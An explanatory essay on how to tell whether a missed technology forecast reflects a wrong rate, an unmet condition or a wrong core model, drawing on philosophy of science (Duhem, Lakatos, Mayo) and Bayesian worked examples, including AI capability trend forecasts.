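# Telling timing errors from model errors when technology forecasts fail

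## What can be wrong in a forecast that misses its date?

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict when a technology will appear, how well it will perform and how quickly people will adopt it. It became an organised discipline after the Second World War, when the United States government wanted to know which technologies would matter to its armed forces. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) traces the modern practice to *Toward New Horizons*, a 1945 report to the Army Air Forces by a committee under Theodore von Kármán. Governments and companies now use these forecasts to plan research and investment.

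Many technology forecasts include a date. When the technology has not arrived by then, or arrives years early, the forecaster can reply that the reasoning was right and only the timing was wrong. That is sometimes true, but sometimes the technology was never going to arrive by the route the forecaster described. A reader cannot tell which happened from the missed date alone.

### The parts of a dated forecast

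A forecaster arrives at a date by calculation, even if only an informal one. The calculation is based on a *core model*, the forecaster's account of which causes will bring the event about, and how. For example, solar modules get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience, and at some price they undercut coal. To get a date from this model, the forecaster needs a rate (how fast the cost falls) and a threshold (the price at which buyers switch). Rates differ widely between technologies. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied 53 technologies with falling costs and found declines of about 2% a year for milk in the United States, 10% for solar modules and 40% for transistors.

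The forecast also assumes certain conditions, such as continued funding or regulatory approval. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) makes one such condition explicit. Its method predicts a technology's cost from the total amount produced so far, and treats future production as known. If a government withdraws a subsidy and nobody builds the factories, the cost forecast will miss, but the model may still be right about how cost depends on production.

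Finally, the forecast's wording may leave unclear what counts as the event happening. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?", a question about the driverless-taxi company. A press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger could each count as expansion, and they come months apart. So two people can agree about everything Waymo does and still disagree about whether a forecast came true on time. The problem can be worse with older forecasts. A researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy who looked for long-range predictions to grade found that vague wording can make their accuracy difficult or impossible to judge.

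Modellers in other fields classify errors in much the same way. *On the concept of model structural error* (2005), an article for water scientists, lists errors in the inputs and boundary conditions, in the model's structure, and in the observations, including any difference in meaning between what the model describes and what people measure. It adds that usually only the total error is visible.

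### Four kinds of error

A *timing error* occurs when the predicted causes produce the event, but on a different date than forecast. The date may be wrong because of a *rate error*, which is a wrong number in the model, such as a growth rate or a threshold. It may also be wrong because of an *unmet condition*, which is something the forecast assumed would happen but didn't, such as funding or permission. A *model error* occurs when the core model omits or misdescribes a cause, so that correcting its numbers would not repair the forecast.

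A timing error can also happen to a forecaster who has made no mistake at all. Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with a steady drift, meaning that it moves by an average amount each year plus a random shock, and that the shocks accumulate. The error of a forecast made τ years ahead is then

error = τ(μ − μ̂) + (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_τ)

where μ is the true yearly drift, μ̂ is the forecaster's estimate of it, and each n is one year's shock. The τ(μ − μ̂) term is a rate error. The sum of the shocks is luck, and it would remain if the forecaster knew the drift perfectly. If the estimate rests on m years of data, the expected squared error grows in proportion to τ + τ²/m, with the shocks contributing τ and the misjudged rate τ²/m. For a forecast ten years ahead from five years of data these come to 10 and 20, so the rate accounts for two thirds of the expected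 squared error and plain luck for one third.

### The 1,000-fold example

Suppose a technology becomes useful once some measure of its performance has improved 1,000-fold, and a forecaster expects the measure to double every year. Ten doublings give a 1,024-fold improvement, so the forecast date is about ten years away. After ten years, the measure is 58 times its starting value.

Performance may be growing 1.5x a year instead of 2x, which gives a 58-fold improvement by year 10 and a 1,000-fold improvement after about 17 years. Or it may be following an S-curve, which rises quickly at first and then flattens towards a ceiling. If the ceiling is 100-fold, the technology will never arrive by this route.

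| Year | Forecast: 2x a year | Slower growth: 1.5x a year | Levelling off at 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 8 | 10 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 58 | 58 |
| 17 | already reached | about 1,000 | 98 |

The missed date is a timing error, caused by a rate error, if growth is slower than forecast, and a model error if performance has a ceiling. In year 10, performance is at the same level in both cases. The year 5 readings differ slightly, 8 against 10, but ordinary measurement noise could hide that difference, so separating the two curves takes other kinds of evidence.

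Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, encountered this problem in real data. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a system's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, that the system completes half the time. METR had fitted an exponential curve to these figures, with a doubling every seven months since 2019. Ge and her co-authors fitted an S-curve to 15 leading models from the same data, and its steepest point was already in the past, in June 2025. The S-curve fit the existing points more closely than the exponential, though the comparison is loose because METR had fitted its curve to a different target. Ge and her co-authors concluded that data alone could not rule out either shape. Another analysis from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons Now 10x/Year*, suggests that growth is not levelling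 off. It puts recent growth at about 10x a year, or a doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

### Where a wrong number ends and a wrong model begins

In the 1,000-fold example, a forecaster who believes in steady growth can try to repair the forecast by re-estimating the rate. If the true curve levels off at 100-fold, the forecast will miss each new date too. In year 10, average growth so far is 1.5x a year, which puts the arrival in year 17. By year 17, the average has dropped to 1.31x and the date moves to year 26. In year 26, it moves to year 39. More data only helps the forecaster find the best-fitting growth rate for a curve of the wrong shape. *Considering discrepancy when calibrating a mechanistic electrophysiology model* (2020) describes the same problem in models of electrical activity in cells. When the model is wrong, extra data makes the modeller more certain of parameter values that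 need not be the true physical values.

The result of this test depends on how the forecaster wrote the model down. Suppose the forecaster had assumed an S-curve from the start, with a ceiling of one million. The ceiling is then one of the model's numbers, and changing it to 100 repairs the forecast, because the model now correctly predicts that the event will never happen. The same failure therefore counts as a rate error. It is still not a timing error, since the event never happens, so having only one number wrong does not mean that only the date was wrong.

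In *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (1995), the statistician David Draper splits a model into structural assumptions and parameters, and notes that the same model can often be split in more than one way. One of his examples concerns Charles Darwin's data on the heights of self-fertilised and cross-fertilised plants. R. A. Fisher analysed the data using a structural assumption that the errors followed a bell curve. George Box and George Tiao later treated the shape of the curve as a parameter, using a single adjustable number to select it from a family that includes the bell curve.

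A miss is harder still to classify when the growth rate changed for a reason. *METR Time Horizons Now 10x/Year* reports that time horizons were growing about 3x a year before 2024 and about 10x a year by early 2026. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* also found a speed-up on several measures, apparently coinciding with the 2024 release of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in steps before answering. A forecaster who had extrapolated the old trend could accurately say that the growth rate was off, and a critic could also accurately say that the forecast left out a cause. The best one can do is probably to take the model as the forecaster stated it before the date and ask whether changing only its numbers would have corrected the forecast.

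### Right dates from wrong models, and early arrivals

A wrong model can also give the right date. The statistician Mark Otto, in Amstat News' *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (2026), crosses good and bad decisions with good and bad outcomes, and the same grid works for forecasts:

| | Date right | Date wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | Deserved success | Timing error |
| **Model wrong** | Lucky hit | Model error and a missed date |

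Otto thinks the lucky combination does the most damage, because the forecaster is rewarded before anyone notices the flaw. In the 1,000-fold example, suppose performance levels off near 100-fold and an unforeseen invention supplies the remaining factor of ten in year 10. The forecaster gets the year right. Asked next about a million-fold improvement, the same forecaster will answer "year 20" by extrapolating a doubling that has already stopped.

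*Predicting the Next Big Thing* argues, from a formal model, two laboratory experiments and published professional forecasts, that an accurate prediction of an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. One possible reason is that people who often predict extreme events on thin evidence will make a good share of the extreme predictions that come true.

A forecast also misses its date when the technology arrives early. If the forecaster had assumed 1.5x a year when the true rate was 2x, the technology would have come seven years early. One current example is Bio Anchors, a 2020 report in which Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an artificial general intelligence (roughly, an AI with the full range of human abilities) and that developers could afford it in the 2050s. Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, judges the premises largely right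 and the date about twenty years too late. He attributes most of the error to the rate of progress in algorithms, which Cotra put at about 30% a year when it was nearer 200%. Because of this and smaller errors, she expected effective computation to grow 3.6x a year, but it grew 10.7x. Putting the corrected figures into a later version of the model moves the date to 2030.

On Alexander's account, this was a rate error. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, had instead objected to the report's whole method and expected some new approach to AI to make its calculation obsolete. Alexander replies that no such shift had come by 2026. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* disputes his verdict.

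### Forecasts that give a probability for every date

A single date hides how sure the forecaster was. Farmer and Lafond argue that point forecasts have limited value unless they are very accurate, and can even be dangerous when uncertainty is large. The alternative is a *date distribution*, which gives a probability for every possible date and for the event never happening. A forecaster in the 1,000-fold example might offer this one:

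| Period | Probability | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1–5 | 10% | 10% |
| Years 6–10 | 40% | 44% |
| Years 11–15 | 20% | 40% |
| Years 16–20 | 10% | 33% |
| Never | 20% | – |

The *median* is the date by which the total probability reaches one half, here the end of year 10. A forecaster who gives "year 10" as the median thinks there is a 50% chance that the event will happen later or never. The *hazard* is the chance that the event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. For years 11–15 it is 40%, which is the 20% probability for those years divided by the 50% that remains after year 10. The hazard in this table falls after year 10 because "never" makes up a growing share of the remaining probability.

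The 20% on "never" is the forecaster's *prior probability*, the probability before the evidence comes in, that performance will level off. The other 80% is the prior probability that growth continues. *Bayes' rule* turns a prior into a *posterior probability*, the probability after the evidence. One multiplies the prior for each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If growth continues, the chance of no arrival by year 10 is 30 out of 80, or 37.5%. If performance levels off, it is 100%. So, once year 10 has passed,

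P(growth continues | no arrival) = (0.8 × 0.375) / (0.8 × 0.375 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.6

Confidence in the core model drops from 80% to 60%. A forecaster who had put 0% on "never" would have started at 100% and stayed there, however many years went by. A possibility with a prior probability of zero also has a posterior probability of zero, which Draper, following Dennis Lindley, calls Cromwell's rule.

### What the forecaster should do next

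The National Research Council holds that a forecast is valuable if it leads to better decisions than people would have made without it, and the right decision after a miss depends on the kind of error. If the rate was wrong, the forecaster can re-estimate it and keep the plan, with a later or earlier date. If a condition was not met, the forecaster should keep watching it, because the forecast may become valid again if the funding or permission returns. If the core model was wrong, every other forecast that rests on it is also in doubt, including any that have come true so far.

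Draper describes a 1980 working group at Stanford University in which 43 economists and energy experts compared ten econometric models of oil prices under twelve scenarios. Their summary said that most of the uncertainty about prices was over "how rapidly they will rise". For 1986, the models averaged about $39 a barrel under the reference scenario, with a 90% range of roughly $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. By one estimate that Draper cites, governments and companies had invested $500 billion based on such forecasts. If prices had only risen more slowly, many of those investors would have had to wait longer for their returns, but a price of $13 was a more serious problem than a delay. Draper attributes part of the failure to giving all the weight to one scenario, since one of the other eleven looked rather like what happened. It would therefore have been hasty to reject all ten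 models.

In year 10 of the 1,000-fold example, a laboratory should stay open for another seven years if growth is slower than forecast, but its staff should be working on something else if there is a ceiling at 100-fold. If the probabilities of these two explanations are 60% and 40%, it may be worth paying for evidence about the ceiling before deciding.

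## Does a missed date show which assumption failed?

Suppose a forecaster said in 2010 that battery-powered airliners would carry paying passengers by 2020. The core model is that manufacturers keep finding ways to store more energy in each kilogram of battery, and that planemakers will build electric airliners once batteries store enough. To get a date, the forecaster also assumed that storage would improve by 7% a year, that double the 2010 level would be enough, that regulators would approve the planes promptly, and that nothing else would delay them. At that rate, storage doubles in about ten years, which gives 2020. Side assumptions like these, which a forecaster needs to get a testable prediction from a core model, are called *auxiliary hypotheses*.

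If 2020 ends with no electric airliners in service, the forecaster can blame any side assumption and keep the core model. Philosophers of science have argued for more than a century about when scientists may do the same.

### Duhem's argument, and Quine's

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that an experiment can never condemn a single hypothesis in physics, only a whole group of them. *Holism a century ago* (Brenner, 1990) traces the argument to 1894.

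One of Duhem's examples is an experiment by Otto Wiener on polarised light. F. E. Neumann had proposed a direction in which such light vibrates. Wiener predicted that, if Neumann was right, two crossing beams should produce alternate light and dark bands. The bands did not appear, and Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that the brightness of light depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré pointed out that Neumann's proposal is consistent with the result if brightness depends on the average potential energy instead.

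The airliner forecast has the same structure:

Suppose assumptions M, r, k, a and n together imply that there will be electric airliners by 2020. There were none by 2020, so at least one of the assumptions is false, but the missed date alone doesn't show which.

Here M is the core model, r is the 7% rate, k is the doubling that planemakers need, a is prompt approval, and n is the assumption that nothing else interferes. Five statements can be true or false in 32 combinations, and the missed date rules out only the one in which all five are true. The forecaster can therefore blame r, and a critic can blame M, without either making a logical error. Duhem compares the physicist to a doctor, who has to guess the location of an illness from its effects on the whole body, whereas a watchmaker can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel.

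Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, extended the argument to all knowledge, including mathematics and logic. He held that people can keep any statement if they make drastic enough changes to their other beliefs, if necessary by pleading hallucination. By the same reasoning, any statement can be revised. A forecaster who wanted to keep even the words "by 2020" could insist that one demonstration flight with a journalist on board counts as passenger service.

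Even so, there can be better reasons to blame one assumption than another. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that Duhem never claimed one could always save a hypothesis by adjusting something else. Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, objects that Quine's version of the thesis makes the group of assumptions that could be at fault far too large. For example, astronomers who calculate an orbit rely on many assumptions, but not on the assumption that bees make honey from nectar.

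Duhem thought that scientists use *good sense* to decide which assumption to give up. After Léon Foucault showed that light travels more slowly in water than in air, Jean-Baptiste Biot gave up the theory that light consists of particles. He could have saved it by changing his assumptions about the particles, but Duhem thought this would have been unreasonable. Duhem admitted that good sense is vague and that both sides of a dispute can claim it for years. Gillies agrees that scientists need good sense but sees it as more a problem to solve than a solution, and notes that Duhem himself rejected atomism and Einstein's theory of relativity.

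### The same rescue, once right and once wrong

In the 1840s Uranus, then the most distant known planet, was not following the orbit astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and blamed an auxiliary hypothesis, the assumed number of planets. They calculated the mass and position an unseen planet would need to pull Uranus off course. In September 1846 astronomers found Neptune less than a degree from the predicted position.

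Mercury's orbit also departed from Newton's theory. Its closest point to the Sun was moving round slightly faster than the theory allowed. Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, with a mass and orbit that would explain the motion, but nobody found it. In 1898 Simon Newcomb put the discrepancy at 41.24 arcseconds a century, give or take 2.09, which is less than an eightieth of a degree. As Gillies says, it would have seemed reasonable to explain such a small gap by changing an auxiliary hypothesis. But the satisfactory explanation came in 1915, when Einstein replaced Newton's theory of gravity with general relativity, which gives 42.89 arcseconds.

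Le Verrier chose the properties of both planets to fit the orbits they were meant to explain, so the fit was poor evidence for either planet. An independent test separated the two cases, because astronomers could look for each planet where it was supposed to be.

A forecaster who blames slow regulators for the missing airliners is offering an untested explanation, as Le Verrier was before anyone looked for the planet he predicted. Many other excuses would also explain the missed date. But if slow regulators are the cause, there should be finished airliners awaiting approval, and anyone can check whether there are.

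### Does the new date come with a new prediction?

The philosophers who tried to replace good sense with a more definite standard disagreed about what makes a rescue acceptable. Their criteria can be compared using two versions of the airliner forecast. The first forecaster gives only the date. The second also publishes a figure for battery storage in each year, and predicts that electric two-seat training planes will go on sale in 2016, when storage reaches one and a half times its 2010 level. These additional predictions all come true. Both forecasters then miss 2020, blame slow regulators and move the date to 2025.

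Karl Popper judged a theory partly by how much it forbids. Lakatos (1968) explains in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* that Popper banned changes that rescue a theory only by making it forbid less, such as declaring that all bodies except seventeen obey Newton's laws. Philosophers often call such changes *ad hoc*.

Changing only the date is open to this objection because it makes the forecast harder to refute. "By 2020" rules out every future in which electric airliners arrive after 2020. "By 2025" allows five more years without them, and nothing observed by any particular year could contradict "eventually". Giving a reason for the delay can restore some of the lost testability. "The planes are ready, but regulators are slow" would be refuted if regulators had no applications to review. Popper's ban applies to the change, not the forecaster's past, so it gives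 the same result for both forecasts. Moving the date to 2025 is acceptable if the forecaster also claims that the planes are ready, and ad hoc otherwise.

Imre Lakatos thought that Popper's approach, at least in its simplest form, would reject theories too quickly. He described science as a competition between *research programmes*. Each programme has a *hard core* of claims that its supporters have decided not to give up, and a *protective belt* of auxiliary hypotheses that they change instead. In a story Lakatos used in his lectures, a planet strays from its predicted orbit and a Newtonian proposes that an unseen planet is responsible. When telescopes fail to find it, the Newtonian proposes that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding it, and suggests sending a satellite to detect the cloud. If the satellite detects nothing, the Newtonian questions the theory behind the satellite's instruments.

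For Lakatos this could still be good science, because every change leads to something new that people can check. He called a programme *progressive* if each new version predicts something its predecessor did not, and if at least some of these predictions come true along the way. Otherwise the programme is *degenerating*. Here are two imaginary histories of the airliner forecast after 2020:

| History | New date | Reason | What else should be true | What people find |
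|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive | 2025 | Regulators are slow | Finished airliners are awaiting approval | Two are |
| Progressive | 2028 | Airports lack chargers | Airlines are holding back approved planes and ordering chargers | They are |
| Degenerating | 2025 | Regulators are slow | Finished airliners are awaiting approval | None are |
| Degenerating | 2030 | The industry needs more time | Nothing in particular | – |

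The forecast that consists only of a date has no earlier successes, but Lakatos wanted people to treat young programmes leniently, so one failed attempt to rescue it would not count heavily against it. After several revisions with no prediction confirmed, it would be degenerating. The forecast with a record could survive a few failures because of its successes with batteries and training planes, but those came before 2020. If each later change of date fails to predict anything new, this forecast also starts to degenerate.

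Even the progressive history in the table leaves some doubt about the core model. The 2010 forecast assumed prompt approval, so if regulators were slow, a condition of the forecast was not met and the core model may be sound. But the forecast did not mention chargers. If airlines cannot use electric planes without them, the core model left out a cause, and correcting the battery figures would not have produced the right date. A forecaster can give a true and well-tested reason for every delay and still gradually replace the original model with a different one.

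### Has the forecast earned a defence?

*Appraising and Amending Theories* (2025) summarizes a 1990 paper of the same name by the psychologist Paul Meehl. Meehl argued that scientists should defend a theory by changing its auxiliary hypotheses only if the theory already has "money in the bank" and is not clearly degenerating. By "money in the bank" he meant a record of successful predictions that would be "damn strange coincidences" if the theory were false. Correctly predicting that it will rain next April adds little to a weather theory's record. Naming the five days on which it will rain adds more, and getting the amount right for each day adds more still.

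Popper had admired the same kind of risk in the 1919 test of Einstein's theory, when astronomers used a solar eclipse to measure how far the Sun bends starlight. *Heads I win, tails you lose?*, a post on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's blog, quotes him stressing that the theory would have been refuted if the effect had definitely been absent.

Under Meehl's condition, the airliner forecast that consists only of a date is not worth rescuing, because it has no successful predictions behind it, though it may still turn out to be right. The other forecast has some support, but less than its list of successes suggests. If batteries had already been improving by 7% a year for decades, anyone could have predicted the storage figures by extending the trend. The prediction about training planes was riskier, because it named a product, a year and a level of storage. Neither success is much evidence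 of whether airlines want to buy electric planes, so the record supports the part of the core model about batteries better than the part about airliners.

Meehl also gives credit for near-misses if the prediction was precise. He would compare the size of the error with the range of values that people considered reasonable beforehand. If informed guesses in 2010 ran from 2015 to 2095, an arrival in 2025 would miss the forecast of 2020 by five years out of 80, which is close. If they ran from 2018 to 2028, the same error would cover half the range. In 2020, however, the forecaster cannot yet claim a near-miss, because the planes have not arrived and nobody knows how large the error will be.

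Newton's theory had an outstanding record when Le Verrier proposed Vulcan, so Meehl's condition would have favoured defending it. That defence was reasonable, but the theory was wrong about Mercury. A good record is a reason to look for a faulty auxiliary hypothesis, but the theory's defenders still have to find one.

### Testing the excuse separately

Mayo (1997), in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, replies to Duhem that scientists often do find out which assumption failed, by testing the auxiliary hypotheses one at a time. She accepts the comparison with a doctor, who cannot dissect the patient, but notes that a doctor can test for strep throat without first listing every other illness that causes a sore throat.

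For Mayo, a hypothesis passes a *severe test* when it fits the results and the test would very probably have given a worse fit if the hypothesis were false. Her main example is the dispute that followed the 1919 eclipse. The measured bending of starlight agreed with Einstein's prediction, which was twice the Newtonian one. For about three years, some scientists tried to save Newton's law by finding another cause for the extra bending. Anderson suggested that the Moon's shadow had cooled the air, which then acted as a lens. His critics calculated that this effect would be far too small under the actual conditions, and that a large enough one would have required a temperature drop that nobody had observed.

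Another rescue from the same eclipse succeeded. One set of photographs from Sobral, Brazil, pointed to the Newtonian value, but Arthur Eddington and others set them aside because the Sun's heat had distorted a mirror. The observers had noted a serious change of focus when they developed plates early on the morning after the eclipse, and the pattern of errors in the photographs supported their explanation. Supporters of Newton had a strong motive to object but could find no good grounds.

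These arguments did not depend on how strongly anyone believed in either theory. Sir Oliver Lodge was passionately committed to the ether, which he thought filled space and allowed him to communicate with his dead son, but his conviction did not count as evidence for his attempt to save Newton's theory. Mayo raises a similar objection to dividing the blame with Bayes' rule, because strong prior belief in a theory can then shift the blame to an auxiliary hypothesis that nobody has examined.

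On her approach, the record of the airliner forecast does not matter. Both forecasters blame the regulators, and both excuses can be checked by looking for applications for approval. The excuse fails if there are none and has some support if there are several. This holds both for the forecaster who was right about batteries and training planes and for the one with no correct forecasts. The size of the delay matters too, as it did for Anderson's shadow. If approval takes two years longer than the forecaster assumed, slow regulators cannot explain why the planes are five years late.

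How the forecaster found the excuse also matters. Mayo imagines a researcher who expects a treatment to cause lung cancer but finds no excess among the people who received it. The researcher then searches the data for something that might have cancelled out the harm, and finds that these people took more vitamins. Such a search would probably find something whether or not the treatment was harmful, so the vitamins are weak evidence that a real harm was cancelled out. Someone who looks for obstacles after a missed date is in a similar position, because over ten years there will nearly always have been a recession, a supplier in trouble or a change in the rules.

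*Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (Rowbottom, 2010) reaches a similar view from a Popperian position, arguing that scientists can measure how well auxiliary hypotheses have stood up to tests and use the results to decide what to do.

This is probably the most useful of the criteria for someone judging a missed date, but it has two limits. First, some excuses cannot be tested separately. The claim that the field still needs one more breakthrough, for example, cannot be checked until the breakthrough comes, and Mayo accepts that there is not always enough information to assign blame. Second, even a well-tested excuse does not show that the core model is right. Duhem concluded that *at least* one assumption is false, so regulators may really be slow and airlines may also have no use for the planes.

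### When should the forecaster give up?

A common objection to Lakatos is that he never says when to abandon a degenerating programme, and his own text supports this objection. He allows any programme a few defeats if it can recover with a new version and some confirmed predictions. He also thinks that people often recognise an experiment as decisive only decades later, and that critics should not eliminate a theory until there is a better one.

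Lakatos's favourite example of patience is William Prout, who claimed in 1815 that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine's measured weight was about 35.5 times hydrogen's. Prout's supporters blamed impure samples and spent decades improving their purification methods. Jean Stas gave up in 1860 and declared the idea baseless. After 1910, Ernest Rutherford's school found that two forms of an element can behave identically in every chemical reaction and still have different weights. Ordinary chlorine is a mixture of two such forms, so in a sense the samples had been impure. Lakatos concludes that there was never any reason to eliminate Prout's programme.

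Anyone whose date has passed can appeal to Prout, but an investor in electric airliners cannot wait a century to find out whether the comparison is fair. Lakatos offers a partial answer. He notes that setbacks lead most scientists to shelve a programme and work on something with easier successes, and he does not treat this as proof that the programme is false. An investor can likewise stop funding a degenerating forecast without having shown that its core model is wrong. Neither Lakatos nor Duhem says how many failed rescues should prompt that decision. Duhem does warn that vanity makes scientists too indulgent towards their own theories, which is a problem when the person explaining a missed date also chose it.

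According to Lakatos, Popper held that intellectual honesty means stating in advance the conditions under which you would give up your position. The airliner forecaster could have done this in 2010 by writing that the core model is wrong if batteries reach double their 2010 storage and no planemaker applies for approval within three years. The three-year limit would be a matter of judgement, but the forecaster would have set it before there was a missed date to excuse.

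## How far should a missed date lower confidence in the model?

A missed date should lower confidence more in a core model that made the date nearly certain than in one that gave it an even chance. Duhem's argument omits this difference because it treats the forecast as a plain statement that turned out false. Dietrich and Honenberger (2020), in *Duhem's problem revisited*, separate this logical problem from an epistemic one, in which people have further information that can justify suspecting one assumption more than another. For a missed date, the most useful further information is how probable the core model made the miss. Bayes' rule can then convert that probability into a loss of confidence.

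### The formula for a failed prediction

Strevens (2001), in *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses*, asks how to divide the blame between a theory and its auxiliary hypotheses when a prediction fails. Write h for the core model and a for all the auxiliary hypotheses together. Before the date, there are three possibilities:

- h and a are both true, with probability P(h)P(a|h)
- h is true and a is false, with probability P(h)(1 − P(a|h))
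- h is false, with probability 1 − P(h)

P(a|h) is the probability that the auxiliary hypotheses hold if the core model is right. If h and a together imply that the event will happen by the date, a miss rules out the first possibility. The other two add up to 1 − P(a|h)P(h), and the new probability of h is its share of that total:

new P(h) = P(h)(1 − P(a|h)) / (1 − P(a|h)P(h))

In the airliner forecast, if the core model is right, the planes arrive by 2020 when the auxiliary hypotheses hold and later when they don't. So P(a|h), or F for short, is the probability under the core model that the planes would arrive by 2020.

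Imagine 100 forecasts whose core models each have an 80% chance of being right, with F = 0.9. About 80 of the models are right, and 72 of those produce the event on time. That leaves eight that are right but late, and 20 that are wrong. A forecaster whose date has passed must be among these 28, so confidence in the model falls from 0.8 to 8/28, or 0.29. Other values of F give very different results:

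| F | Confidence before the date | Confidence after a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.76 |

The surer the forecaster was of the date, the harder it is to argue afterwards that only the date was wrong.

In the 1,000-fold example, F is 62.5%, the chance of arrival by year 10 if growth continued. It is easy to confuse this with the overall chance of arrival by year 10, which was 50%.

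*The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) does the same calculation for a lost letter. There is an 80% chance that the letter is in a desk, and it is equally likely to be in any of the desk's eight drawers. After four empty drawers, half the drawers have been ruled out, so F is 0.5 and the chance that the letter is in the desk is 67%. After seven, that chance is 33%, but the chance of finding the letter in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 33%. Likewise, as years pass without the predicted event, a forecaster can be right to think both that the model is less likely to be correct and that the event is more likely to happen in the next year than ever before.

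How quickly confidence falls after a missed date depends on how widely the forecaster spread the probability over time. Suppose two core models both give a 50% chance of electric airliners by 2020, but one gives 95% by 2025 and the other gives 65%. If confidence in each starts at 0.8, it drops to 0.67 when 2020 passes without electric airliners. If there are still none at the end of 2025, confidence falls to 0.17 in the first model and 0.58 in the second.

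### What if the event could have happened anyway?

The formula assumes that the event cannot happen by the date if the core model is false. That is often too strong. A government might have paid airlines to fly short electric routes with the batteries of 2010, even if batteries never improved. If r is the chance of an arrival by the date when the core model is false, Bayes' rule gives

new P(h) = P(h)(1 − F) / [P(h)(1 − F) + (1 − P(h))(1 − r)]

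With P(h) = 0.8, F = 0.9 and r = 0.3, the core model's probability after the missed date is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.14), or 0.36. This is slightly higher than the earlier result because there was also some chance of planes by 2020 under the rival explanation, so the missed date counts a little against that explanation too.

The calculation is simpler with odds, the probability that the model is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. A missed date multiplies the odds by (1 − F)/(1 − r). Here the multiplier is one seventh, so the odds fall from 4:1 to 4:7.

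If F and r are equal, the miss doesn't change confidence in the model. If F is smaller than r, confidence goes up. For example, suppose someone has 0.8 confidence in a model that gave a 20% chance of planes by 2020, while the alternatives gave 50%. When no planes appear, their confidence should rise to 0.86. How much a missed date counts against a model therefore depends partly on what people who rejected the model expected.

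### Newton's theory and the Moon

The philosopher Jon Dorling made this point with an example from astronomy in a 1979 paper, which he revisited in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (1982). Astronomers had noticed that the Moon's motion was gradually speeding up. Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory accounted for this, which astronomers saw as a triumph for the theory. Then John Couch Adams found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, and the corrected prediction no longer matched the observations. Most astronomers treated this as a minor embarrassment. They kept Newton's theory and gave up the auxiliary assumption that tidal friction and similar influences on the Earth's rotation were too small to matter.

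Dorling asks whether this was reasonable. He guesses that an astronomer of the time would have given Newton's theory (T) a probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary hypothesis (H) a probability of 0.6. He also estimates that only about 2% of the rivals to Newton's theory, weighted by how plausible they seemed, would have produced a speeding-up of the right kind without giving up H. The odds on T were 9 to 1 and the odds on H were 1.5 to 1, so

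new odds on T = 9 / (1 + 0.02 × 1.5) = 8.74

which is a probability of 89.7%. The odds on H, by contrast, are multiplied by 1/500, so its probability falls from 60% to about 0.3%.

H takes most of the blame even when it starts out more probable than T. When Dorling starts with T at 0.6 and H at 0.9, T falls only to 0.56, while H falls to 0.067. The 2% protects Newton's theory because almost every serious alternative did no better at explaining the Moon's motion, so the failure gave astronomers little reason to switch.

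Dorling contrasts this with Karl Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would fall under capitalism. They rose, as most rival theories had predicted, so the failure was much more damaging. If all the rivals to Newton's theory had predicted the Moon's behaviour, the 0.02 in the calculation would have been 1, and confidence in the theory would have fallen to 78%.

A missed technology date is usually more like Marx's case. A rival theory of gravity has to predict a particular motion of the Moon, but someone who doubts that electric airliners are coming only has to predict that there won't be any. For most new technologies in most years, that prediction is correct. Forecasters who compare themselves to the Newtonians therefore probably can't excuse a missed date in the same way.

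### The dispute over Strevens's formula

Strevens argues that the standard Bayesian solution to Duhem's problem, the kind Dorling used, begs the question against people who think the problem has no solution. His own formula uses less information. It counts against the theory only the fact that the theory and its auxiliary hypotheses cannot both be true.

In *Bayesian Confirmation and Auxiliary Hypotheses Revisited* (2005), Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected that this simplification is far stronger than it looks. Strevens replied that they had misread his central claim. In a 2007 rejoinder, they said his reply was useful but did not address their main worries. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis* (2024) compares Dorling's solution with Strevens's and favors Dorling's.

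For dates, Strevens's formula gives the right answer only if a miss is as probable when the core model is false as when the core model is true and an auxiliary hypothesis is false. In the second case the event is late, so a miss is certain. A miss must therefore also be certain when the core model is false, which means that r is zero. This is a fair approximation for a technology that could hardly arrive by any other route, but if there are other routes, the version with r is safer. In the airliner example, the choice between the two versions changes the answer from 0.29 to 0.36, a much smaller effect than that of changing F from 0.9 to 0.5.

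### When the event comes early or late

An early arrival can hurt a model as much as a miss. Suppose that electric airliners had entered service in 2013, when batteries stored only about a fifth more than in 2010. The core model gave a 1% chance of an arrival in that year, because planemakers were supposed to be waiting for storage to double. A rival model, in which airlines accept short flights and heavy batteries, gave 10%. Then

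new P(h) = (0.8 × 0.01) / (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.10) = 0.29

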